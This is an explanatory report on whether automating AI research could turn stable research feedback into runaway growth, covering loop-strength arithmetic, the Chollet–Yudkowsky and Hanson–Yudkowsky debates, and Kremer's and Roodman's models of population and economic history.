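# Whether taking humans out of the research loop turns stable feedback into runaway growth

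## The question and the ideas needed to state it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which the capability of artificial intelligence rises very far and very fast because AI systems improve AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical question in 2026, when AI companies reported that their models were doing a growing share of the companies' research and engineering.

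People use their knowledge and tools to produce better knowledge and tools. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the examples of Iron Age smiths using iron to make more iron, railways carrying the material for new railways, and programmers writing software with software. A research loop is a cycle of this kind in which research produces better tools or AI systems, which then contribute to the next round of research. Such loops have run for thousands of years without runaway growth. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2008 put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years. Hanson also thought that a coming "singularity" could shorten it to between a week and a month.

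In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic explanation of why machines would make such a difference. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine "could design even better machines", and there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

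Good's "unquestionably" is doubtful because a better designer may face a harder design problem, and the designer may not improve fast enough to keep up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues directly against Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something other than intelligence.

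Today's dispute is largely about that objection. Proponents of an intelligence explosion hold that earlier feedback loops stayed stable because every round depended on a human mind, which nobody could redesign, speed up or copy. François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this explanation in 2017. Proponents think automating the researcher removes that limit. Sceptics answer that computing power, experiments, data and training time already set the pace of AI research, so a faster researcher would spend much of the time waiting.

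### Feedback in numbers

Whether gains compound depends on the loop strength, which is the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's, after allowing for research getting harder. Suppose a new algorithm improves an AI system by 10 units, where each unit is the same percentage improvement on what came before. The better system then helps its makers achieve a further gain. If the loop strength is 0.5, the further gain is 5 units, the next is 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If the loop strength is 1.2, the second gain is 12 units, the third is 14.4, and the gains keep growing each round.

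| Loop strength | Gains in rounds 1 to 5 | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 260 | 1,867 |

This arithmetic covers only the extra progress, not what people would have made anyway. When the loop strength is below the threshold of 1, the total extra progress is the first gain divided by one minus the loop strength. Small differences in strength therefore matter more as it approaches 1. The original 10 units grow to 100 at a strength of 0.9 and to 200 at 0.95. So AI could speed up AI research a great deal even if the loop never runs away.

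If every round takes the same time, the table also shows the three courses that growth can take. At 0.5 growth slows, as the system keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each round. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every round, like a savings account at fixed interest. At 1.2 growth accelerates, because the percentage gain keeps rising.

Exponential growth gets faster in absolute terms, so people often mistake it for runaway growth. The savings account earns more money every year, but its interest rate never changes, and a very large increase can take a long time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would still take twenty. Newspapers tend to miss the distinction between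 exponential and runaway growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* describes an AI that becomes 10% smarter, and so 10% faster at making itself smarter, as the start of an intelligence explosion. If "faster" means 10% more improvement per month, the loop strength is exactly 1 and growth is only exponential.

Runaway growth here means self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed. The definition holds these inputs fixed because in practice they grow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that buys three times as many chips may well make faster progress because of the purchase alone, without any feedback from AI to AI research.

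Acceleration in this sense need not make capabilities infinite, although some definitions of an "intelligence explosion" require that. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, use the term only when capabilities become infinite in finite time. In a model of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An explosion in the looser sense, a very large and fast rise, requires only that the loop strength stay above 1 for long enough.

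Some tasks have a low ceiling on how much AI can improve them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which AI can make at most twice as efficient, however good the AI becomes. If AI mostly helps with tasks like this, the result is what they call a growth spurt, which starts as real acceleration and then dies down.

### Why research loops tend to weaken

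Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. Research has diminishing returns in the same way, with the same effort yielding less as the easy finds run out. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research spending, adjusted for inflation, corresponded to more than forty newly approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up the regular doubling of hardware capacity known as Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and they compensated by greatly increasing labour and capital.

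Economists express such relationships as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If a gardener uses 1% more fertiliser and picks 0.3% more tomatoes, the elasticity of the harvest to fertiliser is 0.3. In a research loop, the relevant elasticity is that of new discoveries to the existing stock of technology. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is a large part of why growth has not run away. Past inventions helped researchers make new ones, but by too little, and steady progress took more and more researchers.

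AI adds a second path to the loop, since better algorithms make more capable models and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this path by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, so one weak step makes the whole path weaker. Suppose 1% better algorithms make a model 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.8%. The path then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which adds to the older, direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones.

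The strength of each step depends on what other inputs it needs. A bus company with thirty buses and ten drivers can run only ten buses, and buying ten more would not let it run any more. Buses and drivers are complements, which means that they need each other and the scarce one limits output. Gas and electricity for heating a house are substitutes, because a household can use more of one and less of the other.

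Much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about whether AI researchers and the chips for their experiments are complements or close substitutes. If they are complements, a million extra AI researchers would have to wait for the same machines. If they are close substitutes, the extra researchers could think harder, choose better experiments and run fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, training data and several kinds of computing power as possible bottlenecks, and they do not think the functions linking these inputs to progress are well understood.

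### How an AI model is made

A model such as Claude, Anthropic's main product, is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which a long computation adjusts an enormous set of internal numbers until the program does well on text and practice tasks. Work on a new model begins with ideas, for instance a different mixture of training data. Somebody turns the idea into code. Researchers then run a proxy experiment, a small, cheap training run used to predict what the change would do in a large model. The changes that pass go into the full training run, which often lasts weeks or months. Staff then test what the finished model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and deploy it to customers and colleagues.

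Deployment closes the loop, because the new model can then help with ideas, code and experiments for its successor. The cycle time is the time from an idea for an improvement to a working system that helps with the next improvement. It matters separately from loop strength, because two loops of strength 1.2 behave very differently if one takes a week per round and the other takes a year.

The experiments before a large training run can use far more computing power than the run itself, though the run gets most of the public attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

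For most of the field's history, people drove every one of these steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. According to the company, Claude can also match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People still choose the problems, judge which results to trust and decide when an approach is a dead end. They also review code, which has become a bottleneck because there is so much more of it to read. These are a company's claims about its own product, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Still, the claims describe a division of labour specific enough to be useful, in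 which people choose the problems and check the results, and AI does the work in between.

A closed loop is a research loop in which no step needs a human. Anthropic stated in June that it did not have one.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

People in this debate often use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what it covers. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, sorted the main uses in a research note. All of the uses involve some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, among them Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback. Others count it only if it is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The strictest definition, which Anthropic adopted in June 2026, requires full autonomy, meaning that a system designs and develops its own successor without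 people.

Whether this has already happened depends on the definition. A month before the June definition, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the phrase to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and reported that Anthropic saw early signs of it. By the June definition, Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the June text, later distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs become more and more productive. Hyperdimensional makes nearly the same distinction between strong and weak recursion, and its author sees ample evidence of the weak kind and almost none of the strong.

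An even looser use of the phrase covers things that nobody finds alarming. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades. He meant methods such as evolutionary computation, in which a program refines its performance in response to feedback. He is doubtful about the autonomous version, which he thinks would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

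Cunningham and colleagues stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asked instead whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This report likewise uses the phrase only when discussing an author's own usage. The phrase tends to conflate two things, called here a "closed loop" and "self-sustaining acceleration", and either can occur without the other. In a closed loop with a feedback strength of 0.5, each round of fully automated research would bring half the gain of the one before, so the gains would shrink toward zero. A loop that still had people in it could accelerate for a time if AI took over enough of the work and the remaining human steps did not hold up the rest.

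## The argument that human minds kept past improvement bounded

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, thinks people have long lived inside a self-improving system. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and the internet. Civilisation uses these tools to make better ones, and in his view an AI smarter than any person would only add to them, so better brains would not change how the loop behaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

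Chollet claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He also held that science advances at a roughly constant pace. In his view, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics advances little faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades.

Chollet attributed this steadiness to bottlenecks. As knowledge grows, scientists spend longer in training and each masters a narrower field. A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Robots build better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits, yet something always slows them down. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he granted that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

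Chollet also argued that if the brain set the limit on solving problems, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and they do not. In his view, none of them could build a superhuman AI alone, because that takes a whole civilisation, and he expected the same to hold for an AI that tried to build its successor.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disliked Chollet's essay, though he found some of its critiques valuable. He summarised its last step as the claim that self-improving intelligence is impossible because humans do not recursively improve themselves. Chollet's premise is nearly the opposite. He holds that humanity improves itself all the time through its tools, and that anyone can see how undramatic the result is.

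### Yudkowsky's fixed brain

Yudkowsky had worked out his answer long before Chollet wrote. In the email *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he defended a distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. A process is weakly self-improving if the improver stays the same while working on a growing stock of material, as human brains do with culture, and strongly self-improving if the improvements also make the improver better. He developed the idea in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, the economist who had compared the doubling times of the world economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

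Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Knowledge and tools have fed on themselves and grown, while the brains that use them have kept nearly the same design, speed and size for the past ten thousand years.
2. The brain does a large part of the work in research, and no method or tool has replaced it.
3. Discoveries therefore improve people's tools and methods but hardly touch the brain. Nobody can speed it up, enlarge it or copy it, and every newborn has to learn from scratch.
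4. An AI able to do AI research could apply its discoveries to its own design, and could move to larger and faster hardware.
5. Its research loop would then contain a feedback that human history lacks, so moderate growth in the past is no evidence of moderate growth afterwards.

To show where the new feedback enters, Yudkowsky divides the work behind something like a bridge into levels. Engineers build the bridge using knowledge of gravity. Scientists found that knowledge using methods such as mathematics and experiment. Brains carried out those methods, and natural selection built the brains. People have improved their bridges, knowledge and methods, but they have left the brain as natural selection made it. Suppose somebody gives an AI an ordinary programming problem, such as finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses such an algorithm itself, it can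 install the improved version and become better at solving problems.

Yudkowsky pictured a program rewriting its own code. With models such as Claude, the feedback still exists, but each round takes longer because a better design reaches the next model only through experiments and a training run.

People easily underrate how much the brain contributes, he argued, because they cannot observe their own neural processing. They notice the rule "try to falsify your theories" and give it the credit. A person who hears the rule can learn something important about how to think, but carving it on a rock does nothing. Early AI researchers wrote what they knew about being a scientist into computer code, but this did not produce an artificial scientist.

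Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, objected in the 2006 exchange that culture does change thought itself. He argued that people invented the axiomatic method, and perhaps much of the human ability to model other minds, and then taught these ways of thinking to their children. He saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky allowed that a lot of human mental software may be cultural, but replied, "Try thinking your neurons into running at 200MHz instead of 200Hz." This is a good answer about hardware but a weaker one about design, where Yudkowsky expected gains at least as large but admitted that they were harder to explain.

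Chollet sees longer training and narrower specialisms as a result of growing knowledge. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky blames them on a defect of human brains, which cannot hold all that knowledge or pass it on by copying. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here, because software can be trained once and then duplicated. But copying would not remove Chollet's other bottlenecks, such as the limited number of experiments a laboratory can run.

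On genius, Yudkowsky replied that all humans have practically the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the modest power of geniuses is little evidence about minds that differ more. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without human games to learn from, and played far better than any person. Human players had needed a long tradition to reach their level. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are simple and complete. Much AI research depends on experiments that take time and money, and researchers can't work out the results in advance from a known set of rules.

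Yudkowsky used another game to argue against the claim that only a civilisation can build a superhuman AI. In "Kasparov versus the World", the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky inferred that human groups pool their brainpower badly, since people can exchange thoughts only through slow speech and writing. He also drew on the match in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to *New report*, an outline of it, he found human groups puzzlingly inefficient. But chess favours his argument, because a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, whereas scientists can divide a problem and work on its parts separately.

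### Stall or explosion

The argument so far implies only that the past is a poor guide to the future. Yudkowsky also predicted that when a system improves the part of itself that makes improvements, its progress will either peter out or run away.

He explained the effect of feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year in interest. If the holder spends the interest, the bond has paid $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the holder buys more bonds with the interest, the total compounds. Without reinvestment, the total y grows in proportion to time t, so y = m·t, where m is a constant. With reinvestment, the total grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so dy/dt = m·y, and the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(m·t).

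Yudkowsky generalised this. If a constant improver produces a curve y = f(t), then feeding the output back into the improver gives dy/dt = f(y). A straight line becomes an exponential. He thought that constant human brains had already produced roughly exponential progress in technology. The same step turns an exponential into dy/dt = e^y, which reaches infinity in finite time. He did not expect that to happen literally, but he thought progress was unlikely to keep following the old curve after the change.

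Feedback can also produce little improvement. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into a faster form, can process its own code and become perhaps 50% faster, but it can't then improve itself further. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to stall in the same way, with its programmers continuing to improve it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to further ones. He thought steady growth at a human pace was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

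Capability can keep rising indefinitely even as its growth rate falls. Suppose that the speed of improvement rises with the square root of capability, y, so that dy/dt = √y. Starting from 1, capability reaches 4 after two units of time, 100 after 18 and 10,000 after 198. The growth rate falls from 100% per unit of time at the start to 10% when capability reaches 100, but progress never stops. Any power of y between 0 and 1 gives the same pattern, so it does not require a precise value. People would see a very large and fast rise in capability if the unit of time is a day, but ordinary progress if it is a decade.

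Speed was much of what Yudkowsky meant. He compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons and grows if each releases 1.0006. That number resembles loop strength but measures something else. At a fixed 1.0006, the number of neutrons grows exponentially at a constant rate, so the reaction is not self-sustaining acceleration. It is dangerous because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. Yudkowsky called AI's rapid self-improvement "FOOM" and expected it to take weeks or hours. That requires short rounds as well as strong feedback.

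His one body of evidence against strongly diminishing returns was the evolution of the brain. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. In the 2013 report he went further and inferred that the returns to a larger brain had been increasing over the last few million years.

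This evidence covers minds only up to the human level, where an automated researcher would begin. In 2006, Yudkowsky conceded that evolution might have been searching among poor designs, where large gains were still easy to find, although he thought an AI would make an enormous leap before such gains ran out. Industrial research gives reason for more caution, since chipmakers' research productivity has fallen steeply.

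### Hanson's objections

Hanson accepted that a mind's design can affect how fast it grows, but he doubted that the step from improving tools to improving the improver was as special as Yudkowsky claimed. In reply to the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", he argued that growth through one channel had opened further channels before, so the question was how closely those earlier cases resembled this one. Yudkowsky answered that extending the old trends to an AI that improves its own thinking was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

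Hanson had already tested the theory in June 2008, about five months before that exchange. He reasoned that if changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. Yudkowsky had named natural selection and human culture as the deepest changes, and cells, sex, writing and science as lesser ones. Hanson compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. By his count, perhaps two of the five matched lesser changes and none matched the deepest ones, though he admitted that the fossil record is poor.

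We have better evidence about human history, but Hanson did not think it fitted Yudkowsky's theory any better. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar amount, whereas he took the theory to imply that the arrival of humans had by far the largest effect. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson guessed that networks of specialists mattered more to the arrival of industry than the scientific way of thinking, which had appeared in many times and places without much effect.

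Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. He wanted to measure how fast information improves, and population and production can be misleading measures of that. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves alive. Farming had mattered, he said, because it supported a hundred times as many brains and let some people specialise. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to the improver to speed up growth if past speed-ups were unrelated to such changes. His historical comparison is crude because it relies on a handful of events whose causes are disputed. But his question is fair, because Yudkowsky was forecasting a jump in growth and had no record of earlier jumps that supported his ranking.

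Hanson also argued that an AI system may be able to change every part of its own design and still lack "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Similarly, a new employee may have access to all of a company's code without knowing how to improve it. Access alone doesn't strengthen the feedback loop unless the system has the skill to make useful changes. Yudkowsky's own examples of stalled programs illustrate the same point.

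Hanson's other case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. According to Hanson, a useful tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky blamed the failure largely on weak feedback from Engelbart's results to his next round of work. The episode fits both explanations, because Engelbart's team had better tools but ordinary brains.

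The two also disagreed about which theories deserve trust. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas from the study of economic growth before inventing new ones for a distant event, because thousands of researchers had tested the existing ideas on nearby cases. Yudkowsky asked how an observer using only tested ideas could have foreseen human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do so.

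### Linear science and growing output

Chollet claimed that self-reinforcing systems in practice grow linearly or along an S-curve and cannot sustain exponential growth. Yudkowsky answered in the MIRI reply that a glance at world output refutes this. An economy that doubles every 15 years, as Hanson estimated for the world in 2008, grows exponentially at nearly 5% a year, so Chollet's claim is wrong as a statement about all complex systems.

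World output can grow exponentially even if Chollet's claim about science is right, because output measures the value of goods and services, while he was judging the importance of discoveries. If scientists make one discovery a year and each raises output by 2%, the number of discoveries grows linearly while output grows exponentially, doubling every 35 years. Output also rises when there are more workers and machines, even without new knowledge. Chollet's measure has a weakness too, because there is no agreed unit for comparing quantum mechanics with the discoveries of the 1970s.

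Yudkowsky had run into this difficulty himself. In a postscript to his 2008 post, he withdrew the statement that knowledge grows exponentially. He could believe that people had produced more goods since 1938 than in all earlier history, but he was not sure it made sense to say the same of knowledge. In 2017 he broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science looks linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI, but offered no measurement to support that explanation.

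Boaz (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but he thought science had been speeding up, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He accepted that a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would make discoveries sooner, but he expected future acceleration to come from better tools and understanding.

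The history of world output does support Yudkowsky's argument about bottlenecks. If the economy has kept growing, then every input it needs has either kept up or people have found a way around it. For example, the world did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. This is evidence against the idea that the first serious bottleneck ends growth for good. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because people had decades or centuries to find substitutes, and an explosion over weeks would require finding them within weeks.

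Neither measure gives the loop strength. Estimating it would require knowing how much a given gain in tools or knowledge raised the next gain, with the number of people and the amount of equipment held fixed.

### Why the past fits both accounts

Chollet thinks past growth stayed bounded because every improvement runs into some bottleneck, while Yudkowsky thinks it stayed bounded because the brain was the one part of the process nobody could improve. History should look much the same under either explanation, so the lack of runaway growth refutes neither.

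The bus company from the previous section shows why. Suppose it has always employed ten drivers while its buses got better every year. Nobody can work out from its records alone how many more passengers it would carry with twenty drivers, because it never had twenty. Drivers may have been the limit all along, or the roads may already have been full. Similarly, Chollet cannot infer from centuries of progress with unchanged brains that better brains would make no difference, nor can the proponents infer that better brains would remove the limit. Yudkowsky was careful about this in 2017, when he wrote that he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to make the whole case for an explosion.

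The comparison between humans and chimpanzees comes closest to a case in which brains did change. Humans have built rockets and chimpanzees have not, which is good evidence that a different brain can transform what a species achieves. But humans also have language and a culture that accumulates over generations, and those may account for much of the gap. The comparison is even weaker evidence of how fast a mind already capable of research can improve itself. A better-documented change is that the world has multiplied its number of researchers while the design of their brains stayed the same.

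## What population history says about the human input

The design of the human brain, which Yudkowsky treats as the constant part of research, has hardly changed, but the number of people grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth also sped up. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed, while *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. People had much the same brains in both periods, so the brain's design alone cannot have determined how fast growth was.

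### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), presents a model in which the number of people is part of the loop. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival: any number of people can use the same one at once, as when a million farmers copy the design of one plough. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everybody can benefit from each invention.

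The model has four steps.

1. People produce output, Y, by working a fixed amount of land. If A is the level of technology and p is population, then Y = A·p^α. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
2. Population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below, as Thomas Malthus argued. Better technology therefore leads to more people, who end up no richer than before. If α is two thirds, 1% better technology supports about 3% more people.
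3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Population therefore grows at the rate g·p/(1 − α). When population doubles, so does its growth rate.

If a population takes 1,000 years to double, then 500 years to double again, then 250, and so on, all the doublings fit into 2,000 years, so the population would become infinite on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, presumably in jest, that the date would be Friday 13 November 2026.

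Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. The growth rates below are his, and the doubling times follow from them.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 35 years |

In his simplest statistical fit, each additional billion people was associated with an annual population growth rate about half a percentage point higher. Population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% after he adjusted for the unequal lengths of the periods.

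If Kremer is right, the feedback from knowledge to new knowledge was too weak to explain the acceleration of technology without a growing number of people. He calculated that for this feedback alone to match the population record, every doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by about eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and growth did not speed up nearly that much.

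### Regions separated by the sea

Population and technology rose together, so the world totals alone can't show which caused which. For better evidence, Kremer looked at regions that lost nearly all contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when the last Ice Age ended and rising seas flooded the land bridges between them. If these regions all started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

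The table gives Kremer's population figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas. Kremer set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World's population density, then used the model to calculate the densities of the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
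| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | fitted |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make the bone tools their ancestors used. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. A population can evidently be too small to keep the knowledge it already has.

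Kremer calculates that if the number of people made no difference, the four regions would fall into this order by chance only once in 24 cases. That is suggestive, but there are only four regions, and they differed in more than size. A large landmass is also likely to have more kinds of climate and more plants and animals that people can domesticate. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The comparison is fair evidence that larger populations make more discoveries, but it gives little indication of how many more.

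### What the ancient numbers can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked for the source of Kremer's early population figures. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found that the best-grounded series in newer archaeological data were, if anything, weakly at odds with Kremer's pattern. Garfinkel does not dispute that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks this could equally well have been a one-off change and that Kremer's model probably gives innovation too much credit for earlier growth.

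Kremer's appendix shows how uncertain the population estimates are. For 4000 BC, his main source gives 7 million people, while another gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, the estimates run from 133 million to 300 million, and his main series has 170 million. If the true number was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth between the year 1 and 1500 falls from 0.061% a year to 0.034%, which is slower than the 0.042% of the preceding ten thousand years. One plausible correction therefore removes the acceleration between the two periods. Kremer obtained similar statistical results with three other sets of population estimates, but in all of them the modern rise is so large that it can dominate the fit.

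The long-run series also don't confirm one another, because they share sources. Kremer took most of his early figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Brad De Long based his estimates of world output on Kremer's population numbers, and Hanson (2000) used De Long's estimates. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used estimates also rely heavily on the atlas for all dates before 1500.

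Hanson saw a different pattern in such data. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the model as a sum of exponential curves, each representing a mode of growth with its own fixed rate. The faster modes start so small that they go unnoticed for a long time. One mode dominates until a faster one overtakes it, as farming overtook hunting and industry overtook farming. Hanson extrapolated from the few past modes to a next one in which the economy would double within days.

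Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In its simplest form, the growth rate equals s·y^B, where y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as population growth does in Kremer's model. With any B above 0, output reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path, and estimated B at 0.55. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from output in 2019, the median year in which the fitted model reaches infinity is 2047. He does not take this literally and reads it as a sign that the world economy is unstable. He thinks another economic explosion would most plausibly come through AI, but he also considers collapse possible.

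He then tested the curve against later data that he had not used to fit it. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the model's simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, and growth since 1990 has been surprisingly low. A smooth curve with ordinary random shocks therefore does not describe the Industrial Revolution well.

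In a comment on Garfinkel's review, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of its criticism of the data. He still preferred continuous acceleration to a series of separate jumps, because a model with jumps needs more parameters to fit the same record and is a poor fit to the better data after 1500. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the review mostly tested whether B equals 1, but growth accelerates at any B above 0. Roodman was nevertheless open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes might be entirely in the past.

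Bad data can neither establish a trend nor, as Christiano rightly says, refute one. A forecast that goes to infinity in 2047 depends on the trend being real. The evidence for acceleration after 1500 is much better, but it covers only a few centuries, during which property rights, trade and science were changing along with population.

### When richer people had fewer children

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts at once to every improvement in technology. His fuller model accounts for limits on how fast population can grow, and in it the feedback between population and technology eventually breaks down. Technology grows faster as population rises, until births can no longer keep up and income per person starts to climb. Higher income at first means that more children survive, but at high incomes people have fewer children, partly because their time becomes more valuable and they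 invest more in each child's education. Population growth then slows while technology continues to improve.

Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

In Kremer's model of farming societies, better technology feeds more people, so population is a product of the feedback loop. Since the demographic transition, higher output in rich countries no longer leads to more births, so population is closer to an outside input. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration used here holds the number of people fixed, so it fits the world after the transition. The earlier acceleration depended on a growing population.

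The economist Charles Jones modeled how ideas grow when population is determined independently of technology. In his equation, new technology per year equals g·p·A^φ, where g is a constant, p is population and A is the existing stock of technology. The exponent φ is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to that stock. Kremer's simple model sets φ at 1, but Jones thought it had to be lower because productivity growth after World War II stayed constant or declined while population rose.

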